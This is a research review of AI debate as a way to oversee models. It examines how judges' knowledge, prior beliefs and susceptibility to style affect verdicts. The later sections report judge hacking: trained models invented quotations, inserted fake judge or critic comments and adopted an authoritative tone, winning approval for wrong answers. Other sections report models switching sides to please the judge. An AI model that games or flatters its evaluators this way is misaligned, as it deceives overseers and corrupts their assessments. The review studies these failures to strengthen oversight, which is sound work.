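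Kenton and colleagues (2024) thought the most informative judges were those weaker than the debaters "but not too weak". This suggests that debate helps most when the gap between judge and debaters is intermediate. A simple model shows why that might happen. Let a be the judge's accuracy alone, b the critic's accuracy, and u the share of the critic's advantage that the judge can use:

accuracy after debate = a + u × (b − a)

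A more capable judge can use a larger share of the critic's advantage, but the critic has less of an advantage over that judge. As a made-up example, suppose the critic is right 90% of the time, and the share the judge can use, u, rises steadily from zero for a judge who guesses to 100% for a judge as good as the critic.

| Judge alone | Share of advantage used | Gain from debate | Accuracy after debate |
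|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 points | 50% |
| 60% | 25% | 7.5 points | 67.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 10 points | 80% |
| 80% | 75% | 7.5 points | 87.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points | 90% |

The judge in the middle of the table gains the most from debate, but the judge at the bottom is still the most accurate. An intermediate knowledge gap is therefore a good setting for experiments that look for an effect of debate, but the larger gain isn't a reason to choose a less knowledgeable judge when a better one is available.

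The evidence for this pattern is suggestive. In the 2024 results, GPT-3.5 gained while the weakest and strongest judges lost, which fits the pattern, but GPT-3.5's gain was only just significant. Carro and colleagues say that too small a gap may partly explain their mixed results with AI judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The weakest judge apparently had difficulty choosing between two sophisticated opponents. However, these figures come from a single pair of AI systems. A judge who relies on the two sides agreeing also has little protection if they agree on something false.

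Longer debates may help judges who would otherwise be too weak. In experiments with training on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues (2026) weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. When the solution's author could answer the critic, the judge went back to looking at the mathematics. With this extra turn, training with the weakened judge produced a model almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no extra turn. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

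Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing, but they didn't train their debaters to win. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a forum post about debates before several weaker judges, reports that extra rounds reduced judge hacking when the researchers selected arguments by how well they persuaded the judge. Rebuttals may matter mainly when debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

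None of these comparisons isolates the effect of domain knowledge. A larger model knows more than a smaller one and also reasons better, so either difference could explain its verdicts. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to keep the judge the same and change only the information it can access.

### Judges with a few fact-checks

An experimenter who posted results on an online forum in April 2026 did this with invented worlds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, including their politics and history, and 106 questions about them. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance called the Ossene Compact. The right answer was that it had strengthened the alliance, because the Compact learned to smelt iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

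Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not read the description, but after the debate it could ask a fact-checker, also a copy of the larger model, whether the description supported particular claims. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

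| Questions allowed | Larger judge fooled | Smaller judge fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge picked the wrong side in only 6 of 318 debates with no way to check anything, but in 30 with two questions. The smaller judge made more mistakes throughout, and it also did worst with two questions.

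The experimenter read the debates that a judge had judged correctly without asking questions but incorrectly after asking them, and found two main causes. The first was that the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater when the judge asked about it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying. Errors like this caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

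In the second, the judge asked about a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and took the "yes" as a reason to believe that debater's whole case. Suppose the Compact's rival did keep control of the mountain passes during the blockade. Confirming this wouldn't show that the Compact had grown weaker, because the rival could have kept the passes whichever answer was right. This error accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

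The experiment comes from one person's forum post, and the experimenter only prompted the debaters to argue for their sides, so they were probably much less persuasive than debaters trained to win. There was no direct-answer baseline, so we can't tell whether some of the right answers were easy to guess from their wording. The 318 debates cover only 106 questions, with three debates on each, so they are weaker evidence than 318 separate questions would be. The larger judge's decline is still too big to put down to chance, but the smaller judge's results could all be chance except the one with two questions, which is borderline.

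The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was fooled 1.9% of the time would still judge all 39 correctly almost half the time, so this result doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none. Even a judge that was fooled 5.3% of the time would do so about one time in eight. The apparent recovery between 5 and 20 questions may be partly luck.

### When partial knowledge does harm

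An unreliable fact-check is most dangerous to a judge who is already doing well. Suppose a judge leans towards one debater, checks one of that debater's claims, and changes sides if the fact-checker says "no". If the judge was leaning the right way, the claim is true, and the fact-checker wrongly rejects it with probability e. If the judge was leaning the wrong way, the claim is false, and the fact-checker catches it 90% of the time. With a as the judge's accuracy before the check, checking improves the verdicts only if:

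a × e < 0.9 × (1 − a)

The left side is the share of right verdicts the check overturns, and the right side is the share of wrong verdicts it corrects. For a judge who is 81% accurate without the check, like the smaller model, the check helps as long as the fact-checker wrongly rejects fewer than about 21% of true claims. For a judge who is 98% accurate, like the larger model, the limit is just under 2%. The 90% is invented and real debates are more complicated, but the calculation shows how a fact-checker good enough to help one judge can mislead a more accurate one.

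The harm in this example comes from trusting the fact-checker too much. Suppose the fact-checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and the judge, who starts out 98% confident in a choice, knows this. After hearing "no", the judge should still be 73% confident in that choice and keep it. A judge who gives each new piece of information its proper weight can't become less accurate on average by receiving more, because the judge can always ignore it. The same applies to the second cause of error, since an irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change the judge's mind.

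A judge can make this mistake with their own knowledge too. In one of the programming debates, the proposer and the critic both said, correctly, that a program worked. The judge rejected it because position −1 in a Python list means the last item, so the program would overwrite the wrong entry. Python does work this way, but the program checked for −1 on the line before, so it could never make that error. Elasky and colleagues think the instruction to find an independent counterexample may have encouraged the judge to invent one.

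So partial knowledge isn't generally worse than none. The judges in the QuALITY debates saw only a small part of each story and still usually picked the right side. The quotations they saw were verified, and if one was misleading, the opposing debater could quote other passages. In the invented worlds, the fact-checker made mistakes, and the debaters couldn't respond to its answers. Both problems are fixable, and the experimenter considers the first mostly a design flaw.

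The guarantee for a careful judge assumes that the debaters don't adapt. If a dishonest debater learns that the judge rewards whichever side passes more fact-checks, it can fill its speeches with true but irrelevant statements. A judge who makes no checks can't reward that tactic.

Choosing what to check also takes knowledge. Suppose the judge in the blood-pressure drug dispute can ask one question of someone who has the trial records. A pharmacologist would probably ask whether liver enzymes also rose in patients who took the drug without the painkiller. A layperson might ask whether enzymes rose at all, which neither debater disputes.

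## What happens when the judge already has an opinion?

Hardly any of the judges in the debates so far already had an opinion. When people do have one, a debate can move them towards the truth, but many who start out wrong stay wrong. AI judges respond less predictably. When researchers told them what to believe, a debate weakened a false belief in some models and strengthened it in others.

### Strong views about COVID-19

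For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about the pandemic and picked 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The debates were about narrower claims than these. Rahman and colleagues selected 121 from a collection of claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19. Another was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched each judge with claims related to the survey questions, so that the judge's opinions would be relevant.

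Judges said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. The judges had to rely on its account of those pages.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
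|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's abstract gives gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final scores after debate with final scores after consultancy. Much of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The sceptics' difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the gap between the two groups' differences (p = 0.13).

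The paper's accuracy and switching rates show where debate's advantage came from. The next table gives the percentage of all sessions in which a judge corrected a wrong answer or gave up a right one.

| Judges and procedure | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 17.6% | 10.6% |
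| Sceptical, consultancy | 19.9% | 14.9% |

In this study, judges corrected no more of their mistakes in debates than in consultancies, but they kept more of their right answers. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time, and mainstream judges switched 60% of the time. In a debate, the opponent gives the judge reasons not to switch.

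Confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate changed the minds of 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Some of the most confident judges still changed their minds, which fits the survey experiments in which people moved towards evidence they disliked, even though biased assimilation led them to rate it as weaker.

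Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates. In consultancies, where they heard only one consultant, their scores worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time.

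Some of debate's advantage over consultancy could come from differences between the judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the debates second, using 51 judges from the consultancy sessions whom they chose for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, so the debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected. These differences matter less for the seven-point gain, because the same judges answered before and after each debate. However, no group spent another ten minutes thinking about the claim without a debate, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the arguments.

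The sceptics were also a milder test of false beliefs than their name suggests, since before the debates they were only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges. On many claims, they may have had no mistaken opinion to overcome. Someone can distrust vaccines without having an opinion on whether men or women have more antibodies, for example.

### Hunches about new technology

Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that a false general belief would suggest a false answer. They chose ten developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general statement, followed by ten specific questions with two possible answers each.

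On the topic of supersonic aircraft, the false general statement was that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. A specific question was about US policy in the 1970s. The right answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who believes the general statement should prefer the wrong answer, since there would have been no flights to ban.

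Participants first chose between the two general statements, then answered one specific question and rated their confidence. Their specific answer matched their general belief about 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Each person then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three short turns per side, and answered the question again. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. None of the judges was an expert in the topic, and they were told not to look anything up. Another group questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate.

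| General belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the debate group, 45 of the 92 judges held the false general belief, as did 32 of the 80 in the consultancy group.

At the end of the debate, 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) had the right answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so this group's final accuracy alone doesn't rule out guessing. It also isn't clearly higher than the 48.8% after consultancy. There is stronger evidence that accuracy improved during the debate, because 19 judges changed from the wrong answer to the right one and only four went the other way (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests).

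These two results are compatible because the group's initial accuracy was below 50%. Judges in the study's other four conditions started between 50% and 52%, so this group's 41.3% was probably bad luck, and the 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. But luck doesn't explain the whole gain, because 35% of the judges who were initially wrong switched, compared with only 11% of those who were initially right. If judges had switched at random, the two rates would have been about the same.

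Two other groups read debates and answered individually before a group discussion. Combining their individual answers with the first group's gives a sample of 324 judges, who were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. The 95% interval for the final figure is about 53% to 64%, which is above chance. If the three groups are similar enough to combine, around ten points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

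Judges with a false belief gained more than those with a correct one (24.4 points compared with 8.5), although neither gain is significant after correction for multiple tests. The larger set of 324 judges shows that those with a false belief gained more because more of them had a wrong answer to correct, not because debate worked better on them.

| General belief | Started wrong, then corrected | Started right, then switched |
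|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| False | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

About a third of the judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it, whatever their general belief. The clearer difference, in the last column, is that judges who began with the right answer were more than twice as likely to abandon it if they held a false general belief, perhaps because the wrong side's arguments fitted what they already thought. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a false belief can mislead judges during the debate as well as give them a bad start.

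Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects a judge's general belief or only the answer to one question. For example, after reading about US policy in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 judges in this condition got 58.4% right, almost the same as those who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the sample is too small to be sure. The true accuracy of judges in this condition could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than that of the others.

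Less confident judges again seemed to benefit more. Their accuracy rose by about four points more than that of confident judges, but the difference wasn't significant in any of the ways Carro and colleagues divided the sample. The pattern is consistent with the COVID-19 study, where low-confidence judges were the easiest to correct.

Even after a debate, these judges did much worse than those in the experiments with hidden stories, who picked the right answer 84% to 88% of the time. One reason may be that they couldn't rely on verified quotations. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other side replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had heard of Concorde could settle this immediately, but one who hadn't would have to choose between two confident accounts of history without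 being able to check either. In this case, knowing one relevant fact could matter more than having an open mind.

### AI judges told what to believe

Both research teams also tested AI judges with assigned opinions. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic beliefs of their human judges and asked it to judge in that role. When the debaters knew the role, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role.

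It isn't clear why adopting someone else's opinion would make a judge more accurate. The role didn't make GPT-4o decide more like the person it was imitating, since its verdicts after a debate matched that person's 66.1% of the time with the role and 67.9% without it. In the published instructions for consultancies, only the role-playing judge was told to check that cited evidence came with a source address. If the debate instructions differed in the same way, that could explain part of the improvement. The 78.5% is therefore weak evidence that opinions help, and we can infer little from it about how they affect people.

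Carro and colleagues gave five AI judges either the correct or the false general belief about each technology topic, and also ran each judge without an assigned belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Correct belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
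| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate helped every judge that started with the correct belief, at least slightly. When judges started with a false belief, debate made GPT-5.2 clearly less accurate, but made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, which could be chance, but it also fell, and by more, when the question after the debate was about a different part of the topic. After debate, even the most accurate judge with a false belief was still wrong about 80% of the time.

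An average over correct and false beliefs would hide most of this. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because small changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A consultant had the reverse effect on Claude, which tended to defer to the consultant when it heard only one side. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was correct and rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false.

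The pattern in Claude and GPT-5.2 resembles attitude polarisation, in which mixed evidence makes people on both sides more certain. But unlike people with mistaken opinions, these models were playing a role and already knew most of the right answers. Without an assigned belief, they answered about 85% of the questions correctly before any debate, so the instruction to hold a false belief suppressed that knowledge. They also had to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, yet change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how they balance these two demands.

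Assigned beliefs also distorted confidence. When Claude was assigned a false belief, it was less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so a developer who kept only its most confident verdicts would throw away many of the right ones. Confidence was a more useful guide for human judges, whose accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% when Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with at least 75% confidence. That pool included judges from the group-discussion condition.

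Three small open models did worse simply because they favoured whichever argument came first. Without any assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. When a weak AI judge appears to stick to a false belief, researchers should therefore first check whether the order of the arguments explains the result.

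### Debaters that know the judge's opinion

The debaters in these experiments had to defend the side they were given. A debater that can choose may prefer the side the judge already likes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project the military may use for mass destruction.

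Researchers first asked four AI models for their own views on 300 questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers to reworded versions. Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge whose description suggested disagreement with the model's own view. In one case, a model that put duty above revenge had to choose a side before a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

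When the models were given a description of the judge, they often switched from their earlier view to the side that matched the judge's. Without the description, they rarely switched. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001), so the models adapted to the judge even when they were going to face an opponent.

The study can't show whether this strategy works. The AI judge that decided the debates had no assigned personality and was instructed to be objective. The questions also had no right answers, so nobody could count how often pleasing the judge would have led to a mistake. Switching may even hurt a model's chances of winning, because models won more often when they defended the view they already held.

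The judge may have had leanings of its own. On any given question, it chose the same side in about 85% of debates, regardless of which models were arguing or how well. Carro and colleagues (2025) conclude that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. Alternatively, one side of many questions may have been easier to defend, since some of the dilemmas had a fairly obvious answer.

Systems that try to please the judge would be a serious problem in the original form of debate, where both may give the same answer. If both have learned that most judges believe a popular myth, both might give the myth as their answer, and the judge would hear no case against it. Assigning the systems opposite answers prevents this, but in actual use nobody knows which answers to assign. Hiding the judge's identity would help only partly, because a system trained on thousands of verdicts could learn the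 opinions that judges tend to share.

Debaters' knowledge of the judge's opinion may matter less when their sides are fixed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment with role-playing AI judges, the judges' accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew their beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. Both debaters had the same information, so any advantage from tailoring their arguments may have cancelled out. But neither debater had been trained to win, and one that had been might make better use of knowing the judge's beliefs.

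### Why an opinion is not expertise

These results compare judges by what they believed, not by how much they knew, so the mainstream and correct-belief groups are not a substitute for experts. Someone can accept that vaccines work without knowing any immunology. The mainstream judges' starting accuracy on specific claims was 64.2%, which shows that agreeing with scientists gave them little help with the details. Someone can also correctly guess that astronomers have photographed a black hole without knowing how they did it.

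The correct-belief judges in the technology study started with better odds. If they also had domain knowledge that helped them weigh arguments, they should have corrected their mistakes more often. They did so only slightly more often, 38% of the time compared with 33%, and that difference could easily be chance. An expert might do much better, for example by noticing that a debater has confused a fusion experiment with a power station.

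Expertise could also make a judge harder to classify. Carro and colleagues (2026) treat as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A specialist might reject this as an exaggeration and would then be placed in the false-belief group. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but didn't ask experts in each field to check them.

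Giving an AI model an expert role doesn't solve the problem either. Carro and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of small models to match roles such as physicist and astronomer, expecting these roles to produce correct beliefs. The adjustment lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy before debate from 72.3% to between 59.0% and 65.7%. It added no knowledge of physics and apparently interfered with what the model already knew.

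None of the AI debate studies reviewed here compares real domain experts with laypeople as judges of the same debates. This is partly because these experiments usually follow a design called sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an AI system and researchers check the result against an expert's answers. Experts therefore rarely serve as judges. The design makes sense for preparing for AI systems that know more than any human, since everyone would then be a non-expert. But it leaves open whether a pharmacologist would judge a drug debate better than a layperson, which matters to anyone hiring judges now.

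Such a comparison would need many more judges than the technology study had in its main debate group. If experts were right 70% of the time and laypeople 60%, researchers would need about 350 independent verdicts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to record each judge's initial belief and include people in both groups who leaned towards the wrong answer. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a difference between pharmacologists and laypeople came from what the pharmacologists know about drugs or from which side they already favoured.

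## Does knowledge protect a judge from persuasive but wrong arguments?

Knowing the subject should protect a judge from some persuasive but wrong arguments, though the debate experiments so far don't show how much. In the drug dispute, a pharmacologist could tell whether a technical term about liver enzymes added anything to a debater's case. A layperson couldn't, and might judge the argument by its length, confident tone or technical language. But AI debaters also learn to exploit errors that have little to do with the subject, and even an expert can make those errors.

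### Rewriting one side of a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a change of style can sway a judge. The debates were about four short mystery stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent character whom readers had often suspected. Both systems had the story and could interpret its facts but not invent new ones. Each spoke three times, first to describe the events, then to make its case, and finally to reply.

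The 369 judges were recruited online and had not read the story. Each read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's case and reply in one of four styles. One style repeatedly returned to facts from the opening to exploit anchoring, people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive. The others used logical fallacies, technical or legal-sounding jargon, or extra length. Half of the rewrites were for the side accusing the culprit and half for the side accusing the innocent character, so if judges preferred the rewritten side, they couldn't simply be preferring the truth.

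Verdicts shifted towards the side with the altered style by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker had the altered style and 50% when the opponent had it, and the average shift is half that difference.

| Style | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
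| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, although all four estimates were in the same direction. Only about 75 judges read each style. If jargon really shifts verdicts by 7 points, an experiment would need about 350 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

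Judges were right about 51% of the time, no better than a coin toss, whether or not one side had an altered style, because the styles helped the debater accusing the real culprit as often as they hurt. Unlike the judges in the QuALITY experiments, they had no verified quotations, only the debaters' accounts of mysteries written to mislead. Style can easily tip a verdict when the evidence leaves the judge undecided. In the earlier model of sensitivity and bias, a push toward the wrong side that lowers a guessing judge's chance of being right by 8.6 percentage points would lower an unbiased expert's (d = 2) by about 5.8, even if the expert is just as susceptible to the style.

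The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary differences in style, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed at least one of six AI judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The result also suggests that arguments selected to sway AI judges can sway people. Training would similarly select arguments that work on the judge.

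A bigger limitation is that Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's turns, so the opponent's replies still addressed the original argument. An opponent who saw the rewritten turns could have pointed out a fallacy or explained that a technical term meant nothing. The study shows that style affects people who read a debate, but it didn't test whether an opponent could correct that effect.

### Speaking order and noticing the style

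Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The gap was larger in debates with no altered style (75% versus 32%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

The stories themselves could also explain the gap. The debater who accused the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the comparison is between different mysteries. Differences in difficulty between the stories may not be the whole explanation, because the six AI judges did slightly better on the two stories where that debater spoke second. Settling the question would require debates on the same story in both orders.

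After giving a verdict, judges said which side seemed more biased. Only 30% of those who had read an altered debate picked the altered side. Those who did had chosen that side's suspect 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Recognising the style may have led them to discount it. However, judges who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Many judges also reported noticing bias in debates that Liu and colleagues had not altered (49%, compared with 55% in altered debates). Judges who identified the altered side were about as accurate as the rest (52% compared with 51%), because that side was right half the time. Discounting a manipulative style helps only if the judge can then tell which side has the better evidence.

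Judges' confidence didn't predict their accuracy either. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Keeping only the confident verdicts improved accuracy in earlier experiments, but here it would have kept many wrong ones.

### Experience with debates and mysteries

Liu and colleagues compared judges by their experience of judging debates, debating, and reading or solving mysteries, and by their familiarity with the bias in question. None of these reliably improved accuracy or protected judges from the altered style. Familiarity with the bias made no difference to how often a judge chose the altered side.

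Judges who knew mysteries well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least. This difference is only just significant (p = 0.048) and is one of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Knowledge of mysteries didn't help these judges, just as experience didn't help police investigators detect lies. All of these measures are self-reported and may be inaccurate.

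None of the expertise measures that Liu and colleagues analysed captures domain knowledge. For example, someone who has read a hundred detective novels has no special knowledge of who took a particular necklace. The researchers also asked about education, but did not analyse it as expertise. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on general experience of arguments, but provide little evidence about whether a chemist would resist a misleading argument about chemistry.

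Judges' explanations of their verdicts come closer to showing what domain knowledge might add. In one story, a necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. A guest called Fiona took it, and the clue is the marks of pointed heels in the carpet. The other suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence, 29 correctly chose Fiona, compared with only four of the other 16. Several of those who chose wrongly had focused on the colonel's pockets, which gave him a place to hide the necklace but didn't show that he had taken it.

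A judge who knows a subject should be better at telling a decisive clue from a suggestive one. But the heel marks point to Fiona, so anyone who found them convincing would have chosen her, and these figures don't show that looking for physical evidence improves verdicts. Citing physical evidence didn't protect judges from style either. Across all the altered debates, judges who cited it chose the altered side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave an explanation.

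### How training enlarges a small error

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use. An AI system in training can instead find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error, which is how judge hacking begins.

In a simple model of training, a small advantage can grow quickly. Suppose a debater uses some misleading style in 1% of its debates. It wins 58.6% of those and 50% of the others, matching the 8.6-point advantage that Liu and colleagues measured. Each round of training then scales how often the debater uses each approach in proportion to that approach's win rate. The misleading style's share of debates would reach 54% after 30 rounds and 99% after 60. Real training is more complicated, but it also rewards any approach that wins more often, whatever the reason.

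Training can also find errors that are too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. Suppose a novice judges 1% of small claims wrongly and an expert 0.1%, with the mistakes scattered at random. If a debater can steer the dispute to any of 100 claims, the chance that at least one of them is a claim the judge gets wrong is:

novice: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

expert: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 10%

The expert's knowledge helps a lot here. But if the debater can choose among 1,000 claims, the expert's figure also rises to 63%. A debater with enough claims to choose from, and enough training to learn where the mistakes are, can cancel the expert's advantage.

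Carro and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument that systematic human errors could let dishonest debaters win, though diverse juries might reduce the risk. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies these errors as a weak point of debate and notes that Anthropic's research agenda does too. The post proposes changes to the debate procedure as a partial solution. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) also call for solutions in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*.

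### A judge that knew as much as its student

Kenton and colleagues (2026) observed judge hacking develop as they trained a model on mathematics problems. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own, slightly more than the model could when training began, so the judge had plenty of domain knowledge, at least at first.

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses:

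MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP, FP and FN mean the same as in the F1 formula, and TN is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects. An invented example with 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones shows why the measure is useful.

| Stage of training | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Share approved | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% | 0.69 |
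| Late | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 92% | 0.29 |

The model is no better at mathematics in the second row than in the first, only better at getting the judge to approve wrong answers. Training still seems to be going well when measured by the model's reward, because the reward depends on the share of solutions that the judge approves.

The comparison run without a critic followed this pattern, with rising reward and falling MCC. The model began inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, took shortcuts in its mathematics and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Because the judge's training was frozen, its knowledge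 of mathematics hadn't changed, but it was checking less of what it read.

With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and the model's solutions showed fewer of these tricks. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, up from 72.6% without a critic. A model rewarded directly from an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if training goes on too long.

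*Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a similar pattern without any training. For each of ten programming problems, researchers generated up to 20 solutions and kept the one that most convinced the judge. Without a critic, choosing from more solutions raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but ten problems are too few to show how well the result generalizes.

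In another form of training, a model learns from its own verdicts without a reference answer, so the judge knows exactly as much as the system it judges. This method assumes that a model's verdict on an answer reflects whether the answer is correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this assumption fails for structural reasons. If so, giving the judge as much knowledge as the debater would not be enough to prevent hacking.

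### Why general weaknesses spread

Kenton and colleagues also repeated their training with only a fifth of the problems. The model rewarded from the answer key did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap in rewards was much smaller for the model rewarded by the judge, so what it had learned about convincing the judge carried over more easily to new problems. Their explanation is that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few problems on which hacking works could therefore have a disproportionate effect.

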